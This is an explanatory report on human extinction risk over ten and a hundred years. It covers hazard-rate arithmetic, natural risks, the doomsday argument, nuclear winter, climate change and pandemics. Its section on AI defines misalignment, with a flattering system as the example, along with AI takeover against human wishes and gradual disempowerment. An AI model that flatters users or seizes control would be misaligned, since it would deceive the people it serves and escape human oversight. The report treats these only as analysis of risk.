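# Could AI or another global risk end humanity within ten or a hundred years, and would AGI replace us?

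## What counts as extinction, and how do ten-year and hundred-year risks compare?

Human extinction means that no living humans remain. Researchers who study it consider natural dangers, such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions, and human-made ones, such as nuclear war, climate change, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI). Philosophers and risk analysts have argued about the subject for decades. According to Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), it reached a mass audience in September 2026, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone.

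People often sum up their fears about AI as "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI will cause disaster. The estimate means little unless they specify the disaster and the deadline. Some people mean extinction while others mean a loss of human control, and the period may be the next ten years (to about 2036) or the next hundred (to about 2126).

### The outcomes

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of two wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everyone. With today's population, the first would leave more than 80 million survivors. It would be a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills more than 10% of living people within five years, but only the second war would cause human extinction.

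The 10% threshold comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 forecasters. Rose Hadshar described the tournament in a post written with the institute. The organisers also counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. This is slightly looser than the literal meaning, since a population of a few thousand might recover, but an event would still have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

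Some outcomes are permanent even though many people survive. In an irreversible collapse, humans survive but never regain an advanced civilisation. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level for good. In permanent disempowerment, humans survive, and could be numerous, healthy and rich, but lose for good any real influence over their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how this might happen without a disaster. People and institutions hand over decisions to automated systems, each time for sensible reasons, until human authority is a formality and nobody has a realistic way to take back control.

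"Existential catastrophe" covers both extinction and these other permanent losses. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. The non-extinction cases are hard to forecast because they have to be permanent. As Greaves points out, someone living just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not know for certain that it would last. An observer in 2036 could establish that humans still existed, but could not be sure that a collapse or a loss of control in 2034 was irreversible.

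"Replacement" can mean several things in this debate. AI could do the work by which people earn a living, as when a firm swaps its accountants for software. It could hold the power that officials and owners hold now. Or it could succeed humanity as the next kind of intelligent being on Earth. Only the last of these has to involve extinction, and philosophers disagree about how bad even that would be. Greaves argues that a takeover by successors need not be a catastrophe, from an impartial point of view, if they too are intelligent and sentient. Sienicki and Sienicki count extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. They accept that anyone who thinks successors could carry those prospects forward would have to revise the classification.

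Evidence for one of these outcomes is often poor evidence for another. If an AI system shut down a country's electricity grid, that would show that AI can cause severe disruption, but not that it can kill everyone, because people live in widely scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, an argument for extinction needs an additional mechanism that eliminates the survivors. Similarly, if a company automated most of its jobs, that would be evidence about replacement at work, but very little evidence about whether voters and governments could still change course. Even good evidence that people would survive would not settle whether they would keep any power.

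Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe this century, and a 5% chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone. The chance of extinction by that route is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so quoting the 10% as the risk of extinction would overstate it by a factor of twenty. The calculation also leaves out routes to extinction that don't pass through a global catastrophe first, such as gradual disempowerment.

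### AGI, superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Published definitions vary, so a forecast of "AGI by 2030" can imply different things. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues require the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities. They leave out physical skills and warn that their measure does not directly predict automation. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions, including one from the AI company OpenAI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hadshar reports that the 2022 tournament's follow-up survey described a world in which cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or transforms society just as deeply.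 AGI could meet the first of these definitions while most people kept their jobs, whereas the last comes very close to defining AGI as the ability to replace workers.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in every relevant domain. This is a much higher standard than AGI, and how quickly AI could get from AGI to superintelligence is a separate question.

Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its developers intended. A system can be misaligned without being hostile or conscious. For example, a developer might try to train a helpful system by rewarding answers that users like, and end up with one that flatters them.

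An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes, whether or not they kill people. If the takeover lasts and people survive it, the result is permanent disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes on work and decisions, could lead to the same result without any seizure of power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a similar distinction between sudden, decisive catastrophes and accumulating ones.

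### How risk adds up

The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *h*. If the hazard is the same every year, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance that the event happens at some point in those years is

P = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

The same formula works with decades in place of years. If the risk is a constant 10% per century, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving all ten decades, so the chance of surviving each one is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895. The risk per decade is about 1.05%, slightly more than a tenth of 10%, because humanity faces the risk in later decades only if it survives the earlier ones.

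If the risk is a constant 10% per decade, the chance of surviving a century is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the risk over the century is about 65%. If two people both say "10%" but one means over a century and the other means over a decade, their estimates of the risk by 2126 differ by about 55 percentage points, assuming both think the risk is constant.

### When the hazard changes

Asteroids strike at much the same average rate from one century to the next, so it is fair to treat their hazard as steady, but that assumption is a poor one for a new technology. Nuclear war was impossible in 1930 because nuclear weapons did not exist. Since their invention, the hazard has depended on how many there are and how governments handle them.

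Risk analysts distinguish state risks from step risks, terms that EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Asteroids are the usual example of a state risk and advanced AI of a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that total risk would jump when the first superintelligence appeared and then probably stop rising, either because the catastrophe had happened or because the new system could prevent any others. The second possibility rests on the large assumption that a superintelligence would be both able and inclined to protect people.

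When the hazard varies, the formula needs a separate *h* for each year, and the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of the yearly survival chances. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a continuous version, in which the hazard is a curve over time. The area under the whole hundred-year curve determines the risk for the century, and the area under its first ten years determines the risk for the decade.

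The same hundred-year risk can go with very different ten-year risks, depending on when the danger comes. Suppose the risk of extinction between 2026 and 2126 is 10%. If the annual risk is constant, the risk in the first decade is about 1.05%. If nearly all the danger comes from a technology that arrives in 2032 and is safely under control by 2036, the ten-year risk is close to 10%. If the same technology arrives in 2060, the ten-year risk is close to zero. Without assumptions about timing, a hundred-year estimate sets only an upper limit on the ten-year risk.

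Forecasters do not assume that the risk of extinction is the same every year. In the 2022 tournament, according to Hadshar, the median superforecaster (someone with a measured record of accurate forecasts) put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 about 3,800 times higher than the risk by 2030, although the period was only about ten times as long.

### Does the danger pass?

Many writers who think the risk is high also expect it to fall. They think humanity is in a "time of perils", an idea usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. In their view, technology has given people the means to destroy themselves before they have learned to handle it, but humanity will be much safer if it survives this period.

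Whether the risk falls after the first decade greatly affects the hundred-year figure. Suppose the risk is 10% in the decade when a dangerous technology arrives. If it then drops to 0.1% per decade, the risk over the century is about 11%. If it stays at 10% per decade, the century's risk is 65%, as in the steady case above. People could not tell from the events of the first decade which case they were in.

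Thorstad thinks the evidence for a fall in risk is weak. People who believe that risk is high now usually point to technologies of unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall must explain what will lower it enough. The time of perils also has to be short. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of lasting two centuries but only about an 11% chance of lasting ten.

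He considers three explanations and finds none of them convincing. One is that humanity will grow wiser, which he finds short on detail. He estimates that even uniting the world's large countries under a single decision-maker would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to whoever was deciding, which is far short of the drop in risk the argument requires. Another explanation is that people will settle other planets, which would protect against an asteroid but hardly against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken control of Earth.

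The explanation Thorstad takes most seriously is an economic one from earlier work by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks come from technology itself. He adds that the model assumes societies divide their resources well, though every country would like the others to pay for global safety.

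Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it strongly, but they offer a new model that they believe survives the criticism. In it, every technological advance makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. But a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the danger, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for early detection of new diseases. A society accepts the risk while it is poor and badly needs the growth, but not once it is rich. Under certain conditions, the hazard rises and then falls fast enough that humanity has a real chance of lasting indefinitely.

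This shows that risk could fall even if technology keeps getting more dangerous, provided governments choose roughly the best policy. By contrast, in one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI speeds up growth, nobody works to reduce the risk, and the hazard keeps rising as the economy expands. Each of these curves depends largely on its model's assumptions, and there is no record of past extinctions by technology to check them against. Thorstad also sets aside what may be the most important possibility for a forecast to 2126, that AI itself ends the time of perils by putting civilisation under one controller able to manage every other risk.

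### The dates in published forecasts

Published forecasts mostly give probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, as the 2022 tournament did. These dates only approximate the ten-year and hundred-year horizons, which end in 2036 and 2126. The mismatch may be small for the hundred-year horizon. If the hazard were constant, a 10% risk between now and 2100 would grow to about 13% by 2126, and if the danger came early, the extra years would add almost nothing. The ten-year horizon is harder to match, because a forecast for 2030 leaves out six of the ten years and one for 2050 includes fourteen extra years. If AGI or superintelligence arrives in the early 2030s, the six years missing from the 2030 forecast could hold most of the risk.

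## How likely is extinction from natural causes?

The risk of extinction from natural causes is the easiest to put an upper limit on, because *Homo sapiens* has survived natural dangers for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99 to the 2,000th power, or about one in 500 million. Unless humanity has been extraordinarily lucky, the natural risk must be much lower than 1% per century.

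### The limit from survival so far

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this reasoning to put an upper bound on the annual risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. They assume a constant extinction rate, *μ*, which fits the fossil record of many other groups reasonably well, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). For each value of *μ*, they calculate how likely humanity's survival would have been and reject the values that make it too improbable.

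If the annual risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten. Humanity could have been that lucky, so we can be only modestly confident that the true risk is below 1 in 87,000.

The 200,000 years come from fossils found in Ethiopia. If the count starts instead with the emergence of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the tighter limit becomes 1 in 870,000. That figure is less secure for our own species, since the genus survived while species within it, such as *Homo erectus*, died out. Converted to the two horizons, the limits are:

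| Record of survival | Confidence | Annual risk below | Ten-year risk below | Hundred-year risk below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | Near certain | 1 in 14,000 | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 200,000 years | Modest | 1 in 87,000 | 0.011% | 0.11% |
| 2 million years | Modest | 1 in 870,000 | 0.0011% | 0.011% |

These are upper limits, so the real risk could be far lower. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.0043% chance of extinction from non-human causes by 2100.

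### Survivorship bias

Only a species that has survived can do this calculation. If science takes a very long time to develop, every species able to date its own fossils will find that it has survived for a long time, even if most species like it went extinct early. Its long survival would then be poor evidence that its risk of extinction is low.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this worry with four models of how a species becomes capable of studying its own past. In the simplest, the change happens in a single step that has the same probability every year. However slow they make that step, the limits rise by less than a factor of two. This is because when extinction is frequent, the few species that develop science must do so unusually fast. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years but typically needs a million to develop science. The rare species that succeeds will usually have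 taken only about 1,000 years, so its scientists will find a short record. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence that the risk is low.

In one of the other models, the step becomes more likely over time, and in another, several steps must happen in sequence. Both give similar results unless their settings make early science almost impossible. The inference fails completely only in the fourth model, where science takes a fixed time that no species can shorten. If that time were 195,000 years, we could learn almost nothing about the risk from a 200,000-year record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some communities could be more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timing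 was probably not fixed.

They also check the limits against extinction rates that depend little on whether humans survived to study them. Their highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 0.018% per century for a single species. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. Both rates are well below the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, so a large natural risk is unlikely to have been missed because of survivorship bias.

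### Asteroids and comets

An asteroid about 10 km across probably wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Such an impact does most of its global harm through the atmosphere. According to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025), the dust alone could block enough sunlight to stop photosynthesis, and the impact could also cause acid rain and fires on several continents.

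Large asteroid impacts are very rare. In *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroids that pass near Earth, asteroids over 1 km across hit Earth once every 640,000 years on average, and those over 5 km about once every 33 million years. Estimates for asteroids over 10 km differ widely. Mani, Erwin and Johnson (2023), in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, give one impact every 100 million years, while the simulations in *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids* (2017) give one every 1.2 billion years.

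The risk this century is lower than these averages imply, because astronomers have found most of the large asteroids. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 over 1 km across and estimates that about 50 remain undiscovered. *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues, 2023) finds that none of the known ones threatens Earth in the next hundred years. If the undiscovered 5% are as likely to hit Earth as the average asteroid of their size, the chance that an asteroid over 1 km across hits Earth is about 1 in 120,000 in the next hundred years and 1 in 1.2 million in the next ten.

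With enough warning, people might also be able to prevent an impact. In NASA's DART test, a spacecraft measurably changed the orbit of an asteroid moon about 150 metres across. A 1 km asteroid of the same density would have about 300 times the mass, so the test does not show that people could deflect one that large.

Even a very large impact would probably leave survivors, because humans live in almost every climate, eat almost anything and number in the billions. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, argues that some places would remain safe after a 10 km impact, and uses an object about 100 km wide as his benchmark for extinction. An impact that large would boil the top 200 metres of the oceans and leave no refuge. He estimates a chance of about 1 in 450 billion that a comet of this size will hit Earth with little warning in the next hundred years. But he chose 100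 km because it would kill nearly everything, and a much smaller object might still kill every human. Toby Ord thinks a repeat of the dinosaur impact would threaten extinction.

### Supervolcanoes

Very large eruptions are much more frequent than large impacts. A super-eruption, of magnitude 8 or more, throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) estimates that one happens every 17,000 years on average, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. That is a chance of about 0.6% per century, or 0.06% per decade. An earlier estimate was one every 45,000 to 714,000 years. Rougier and colleagues think those figures were too high because they relied on a record going back 36 million years, and many eruptions from that period have left no trace that geologists could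 find.

The main danger to people far from the volcano is hunger. Sulphur gas from an eruption forms acid droplets high in the atmosphere, which reflect sunlight and cool the surface. After the magnitude 7 eruption of Tambora in 1815, Europe's next summer was 1–2°C colder than normal. Mani and colleagues report simulations in which an eruption like Toba's in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago would cool and dry most of the world today, and billions of people could starve.

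But humans survived Toba, and probably many other super-eruptions. At a rate of one every 17,000 years, about a dozen would have occurred in the past 200,000 years, so an average super-eruption cannot be very likely to cause extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite evidence against some researchers' claim that Toba nearly wiped humans out, including signs that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, though they accept that a short, severe crisis could have escaped notice. Volcanologists remain sceptical that any single eruption could end humanity, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025).

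Flood basalts are a more plausible cause of extinction. These vast outpourings of lava may have contributed to three of the five largest mass extinctions, but they happen only once every 20 to 30 million years. They also last for hundreds of thousands of years, so even if one began tomorrow, most of its effects would come long after 2126.

### Gott's argument

Two further arguments try to infer humanity's prospects from all causes, natural or not, using only its place in history. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the simpler one in 1993. Gott assumes that we are not observing humanity at a special moment, so the present is equally likely to fall at any point in its total lifespan. If humanity has existed for *t* years, the chance that it ends within the next *y* years is

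P = *y* / (*t* + *y*)

To see why, suppose humanity ends exactly *y* years from now. The present would then be a fraction *t*/(*t* + *y*) of the way through its history. If humanity ends sooner, the present is further through its history than that, and the chance of this is 1 − *t*/(*t* + *y*), or *y*/(*t* + *y*). For a species 200,000 years old, the chance of ending within 100 years is 100/200,100, or about 0.05%, and the chance of ending within ten years is about 0.005%.

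Gott had applied the same reasoning to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave it an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. One success is weak evidence, and the rule works poorly when people know more about something than its age. For example, it gives a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180. The physicist Carlton Caves has criticised it for this reason. People know a good deal about what could end humanity, and Gott's formula uses none of it.

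The estimate also depends on whether one counts years or births. Roughly 100 billion humans have been born so far, and about 130 million more are born each year, or 13 billion per century. If the present is a random point in the sequence of human births rather than in time, the chance of extinction within the next century is 13/113, or about 11.5%. That is 230 times the figure based on years, and Gott's assumption alone gives no reason to prefer either.

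### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed a more careful argument from birth rank, a person's position in the order of all human births. It starts with a person's existing beliefs about the future and updates them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

Suppose there are only two possibilities. Under "doom soon", 200 billion humans will ever live. Under "doom late", 200 trillion will. Someone who has studied the actual dangers gives doom soon a probability of 1%. They then consider that their own birth rank is about 100 billion. If they are equally likely to be any human who ever lives, the chance of having that exact rank is 1 in 200 billion under doom soon and 1 in 200 trillion under doom late. The evidence therefore favours doom soon by a factor of 1,000:

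P(doom soon | rank) = (0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 91%

The same reasoning is uncontroversial for lottery tickets. If a box holds either ten numbered tickets or 10,000, and someone draws number seven, the box probably holds ten.

Even if the argument works, extinction may be centuries away. At today's birth rate, the 100 billion births remaining under "doom soon" would take about 770 years. Someone could run the same calculation with an earlier end date, but the result would still depend on how likely they thought that date was beforehand.

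Many critics reject the comparison with the lottery because nobody assigns people their place in the order of human births by a random draw. Leslie's defenders reply that a person who knows nothing else about their place should reason as if it were random. If every human who ever lives guessed that they were not among the first 5% to be born, 95% of them would be right.

That reply requires deciding who counts as one of "us", a group called the reference class, and there is no agreed principle for choosing it. The class could include earlier human species, all of *Homo sapiens*, or only people who have heard of the doomsday argument. Each choice gives a different rank and a different total. The last group began only in the 1980s and could end because people lost interest. If the class excludes any future beings who replace humans, it might end because descendants or machines replaced us rather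 than because of a disaster.

A different reply accepts the random sampling but adds the self-indication assumption, which holds that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Since doom late contains 1,000 times as many people as doom soon, existing favours doom late by a factor of 1,000. This exactly cancels the update from birth rank and returns the probability of doom soon to 1%. The physicist Dennis Dieks made an early version of this reply in 1992.

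The assumption also has an awkward consequence, which Nick Bostrom illustrates with a thought experiment about a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the two remaining theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people find this absurd, but some philosophers accept it to avoid the doomsday conclusion.

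Philosophers disagree about the argument. Leslie thought it should make people considerably more worried about extinction. Bostrom, in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), judged it inconclusive, largely because of the reference class problem. Many others are confident that it fails but disagree about which step is wrong. Because its basic assumptions are still disputed, the argument is a poor basis for a forecast to 2036 or 2126.

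### Dangers without a long record

The limits inferred from humanity's survival are much firmer, but they apply only to risks that have not increased. Modern conditions could make some natural dangers worse. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have died out locally, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the record does not account for the fragility of modern civilisation. But for natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year, modern conditions would have to have made it at least 14 times as dangerous, or at least 870 times if the tightest limit is right.

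The same method gives almost no reassurance about dangers that people have created recently. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the one-in-ten standard that gave the limit of 1 in 87,000, surviving those 81 years rules out only an annual extinction risk above about 2.8%. A risk at that level would still mean a 94% chance of extinction within a century. The method can't be applied at all to a technology that nobody has built yet, because there are no years of survival to count.

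## Could nuclear war, climate change or a pandemic kill everyone?

Nuclear war, climate change and engineered diseases are such new dangers that researchers have to judge them by working out how each would kill people and who would survive.

The 2022 tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a disaster would have to kill about 99.99994% of them to cross that threshold. Three disasters in a row, each killing 99% of the people then alive, would still leave about 8,200.

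Each successive disaster would probably have a harder time killing everyone left, because the people who survive a disaster tend to be the hardest to reach. But they would also be hungrier and poorer, with few hospitals and little fuel, so a later disaster might kill them more easily.

### How few people are enough?

A minimum viable population is the smallest population with a good chance, usually 95% or 99%, of surviving for a fixed period such as a century. Very small groups tend to die out because inbreeding brings out inherited disorders, and because one bad harvest or a run of male births can wipe out a group of fifty people but not one of five thousand.

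A population needs at least 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run, and 500 to keep enough genetic variety for the long run, according to a common rule of thumb in conservation biology. These figures assume that everyone contributes equally to the next generation, which doesn't happen in real populations, so the headcount has to be several times higher. By this standard, 5,000 people could well be enough if they lived in one region, but might not be if they were scattered across a hundred islands without boats. Recovery would be slow even if they survived, since 5,000 people growing at 1% a year would take about 1,440 years to reach 8.2 billion again.

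Some people are much better placed to survive than others. Iceland and New Zealand are far from likely targets and produce a lot of food. A few groups in the Amazon and New Guinea hardly depend on the outside world. Hadshar reports that forecasters in the 2022 tournament made the same point about AI, arguing that millions of people live very remotely and that killing them would take a lot of resources.

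Stored food also lasts longer when fewer people are eating it. Grain that would feed everyone for three months would feed 1% of them for 25 years, if it kept that long and the survivors could get to it.

To cause extinction, a disaster has to reach people almost everywhere and last longer than they can survive, but one that does neither could still kill billions.

### Nuclear war

The explosions in a nuclear war would alone fall far short of killing everyone. In one scenario for a war among the major powers, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit targets in seven countries and kill 360 million people directly. That is about 4% of the world's population, less than half the share needed to count as a global catastrophe. The worst radioactive contamination of soil and water would be near the targets.

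The wider danger is famine caused by nuclear winter. Burning cities can produce firestorms, in which many fires merge and their heat carries soot high into the air. Rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere has almost no rain, and sunlight warms the soot there so that it rises further. It can stay for years, spread around the globe and shade the ground. Wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 showed this on a small scale. Their smoke reached the stratosphere, rose as the sun warmed it and stayed for months.

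Climate, crop and fishery simulations from 2022 estimated how this process would affect the food supply. The first five wars below are between India and Pakistan, and the last is the war among the major powers.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
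| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the world's croplands cool by almost 15°C. For comparison, the planet as a whole was about 5°C colder than today during the last ice age. Three to four years after the war, the main crops produce around 90% fewer calories. Fish stocks suffer less, but people get too few of their calories from the sea for fishing to fill the gap.

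The famine figures depend heavily on how people behave. The simulations assume that countries stop trading food and use up their stores in the first year, and that people eat half of the grain that would have gone to livestock. They also assume that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day and gives everyone else nothing. Real governments would probably share food less efficiently, so more people would die. The simulations leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, killing frosts and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach crops through a damaged ozone layer, all of which could raise the death toll. They also leave out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, which could save lives.

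Even in the largest war, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied would still have food. If all 360 million direct deaths were from that group, about a billion people would remain, or 200,000 times the extinction threshold. Many would be in Australia and New Zealand. In the simulations, Australian wheat yields either rise or drop only slightly, though the country might have to feed many refugees.

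Scientists disagree about how bad the climate effects of a nuclear war would be (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot reached the stratosphere to change the global climate much. Some of the scientists behind the nuclear winter research replied that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn.

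The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review ordered by the US Congress, examined each step from detonation to famine but ran no simulations of its own. It found that the uncertainty grows with each step. How cities would burn and how societies would respond are especially uncertain. Nobody has good data on how much fuel a modern city contains, whether rubble burns like standing buildings, how high the smoke would rise or how much of it rain would remove on the way up.

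The committee also thought that many earlier studies had assumed implausibly large wars. It judged that countries would more likely use about half of their arsenals than all of them. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the last row of the table. A smaller war would probably produce less soot, although the amount also depends on the targets.

Other findings point the opposite way. The ocean could stay cold for decades after the soot clears, and spreading snow and ice might reflect enough sunlight to cause long-lasting ice-age conditions. The committee did not consider fallout, which was outside its remit.

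Most analysts still expect some people to survive, because the cooling would be mildest in parts of the Southern Hemisphere and the worst of it would last years rather than generations. Larger arsenals would not worsen the cooling in proportion, since the effect on sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough, according to the National Academies committee. This matters over a hundred years because governments could rebuild their stockpiles from about 12,000 warheads today to the 1980s level of around 70,000.

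The more plausible route from nuclear war to extinction is slow. Survivors might lose the tools and knowledge that modern farming needs, split into small groups, and then face an epidemic or another war. This is hard to rule out over a century, but it would require a long run of failures in every surviving region.

### Climate change

Climate change lasts much longer than a nuclear winter, but it comes on slowly enough for people to move, change their crops and build defences. The UN Environment Programme's 2025 *Emissions Gap Report* projects about 2.8°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100 if governments keep their current policies, and 2.3–2.5°C if they also meet their pledges. Warming could be higher, because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and because governments could weaken their policies.

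*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and colleagues, argued that researchers had neglected these worse cases. It pointed out that the main scientific assessments give warming above 3°C less attention than its probability deserves. It also listed ways the climate could change abruptly. In one model, for example, the low clouds that shade the subtropical oceans break up at very high carbon dioxide levels, adding about 8°C of warming.

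They considered heat itself, but were mainly concerned with how famine, extreme weather, war and disease could make one another worse. A country that loses its harvest may go to war over water, and the war may stop its neighbours from planting. Another of their examples is spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. If a war or pandemic interrupted the spraying, decades of suppressed warming would arrive within a few years, when people were least able to cope.

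Kemp and colleagues argued that nobody had studied the possibility of human extinction from climate change well enough to dismiss it, though they did not claim it was likely. Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that climate research already relies too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Both complaints could be right, since a study can assume far too much coal burning and still ignore the risk that food shortages lead one country to attack another. But Kemp and colleagues' argument does not explain how climate change could kill the last few thousand people.

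Heat alone probably could not kill everyone. People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. Scientists measure this with the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool a wet surface. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued that nobody could survive a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C for more than several hours, even resting in the shade. In later laboratory tests, healthy young people started to overheat at wet-bulb temperatures several degrees lower.

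Sherwood and Huber calculated that some regions would begin to pass the 35°C limit regularly with about 7°C of global warming. At 11–12°C, about four times the warming in the current-policy projection, these regions would include most of the places where people now live. There would still be cooler land near the poles and high in the mountains. The distant past also suggests that a very hot Earth can support large animals. About 50 million years ago, the planet was at least 10°C warmer than before industrialisation, and mammals flourished, though they had much longer to adapt.

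A runaway greenhouse effect would boil away the oceans and leave people nowhere to live, but climate scientists think that burning fossil fuels almost certainly could not cause one.

The risk of climate change directly causing human extinction by 2036 is close to zero, because temperatures cannot rise nearly enough in ten years. Over a hundred years, it would probably add to extinction risk mainly in indirect ways. It could make nuclear war more likely and leave people with less spare food when another disaster struck.

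### Natural and engineered pandemics

Natural diseases have killed huge numbers of people without threatening the whole species. The Black Death killed a third to a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. In parts of the Americas, the diseases that Europeans brought, together with war and forced labour, killed around 90% of the population.

Outbreaks usually end before they reach everyone. In a standard model, each infected person would infect R₀ others if nobody were immune. If people mix evenly, the share of the population that ever catches the disease, *z*, satisfies

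*z* = 1 − e^(−R₀*z*)

When R₀ is 3, *z* is about 94%, so the outbreak ends with about 6% of people, or nearly 500 million worldwide, never infected. They escape because too few people around them can still catch the disease and pass it on. A more contagious disease would leave fewer people uninfected. But people do not mix evenly, and the residents of a remote island may meet no outsiders for months, so a real outbreak usually infects fewer people than the model predicts.

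The disease would also have to kill almost everyone it infected. People's immune systems vary a great deal, and for most diseases some people have natural resistance. For example, about 1% of people of European descent have two copies of a gene variant that protects them from most strains of HIV. People who die very quickly have less time to infect others, so the deadliest strains often spread less well.

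Disease has driven some animals extinct. A fungus that attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians has probably wiped out dozens of species. It infects many kinds of amphibian and can survive for a time in water, so it does not disappear when one species becomes rare. A disease that depends on humans, however, runs out of hosts as people die or keep apart.

Engineered diseases worry researchers more than natural ones because their makers could design them to cause harm. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host is usually a side effect. A weapon-maker would not have to accept the same trade-offs, and could release a disease in many places at once. This is the main reason Toby Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at 3.3% from engineered pandemics and only 0.01% from natural ones.

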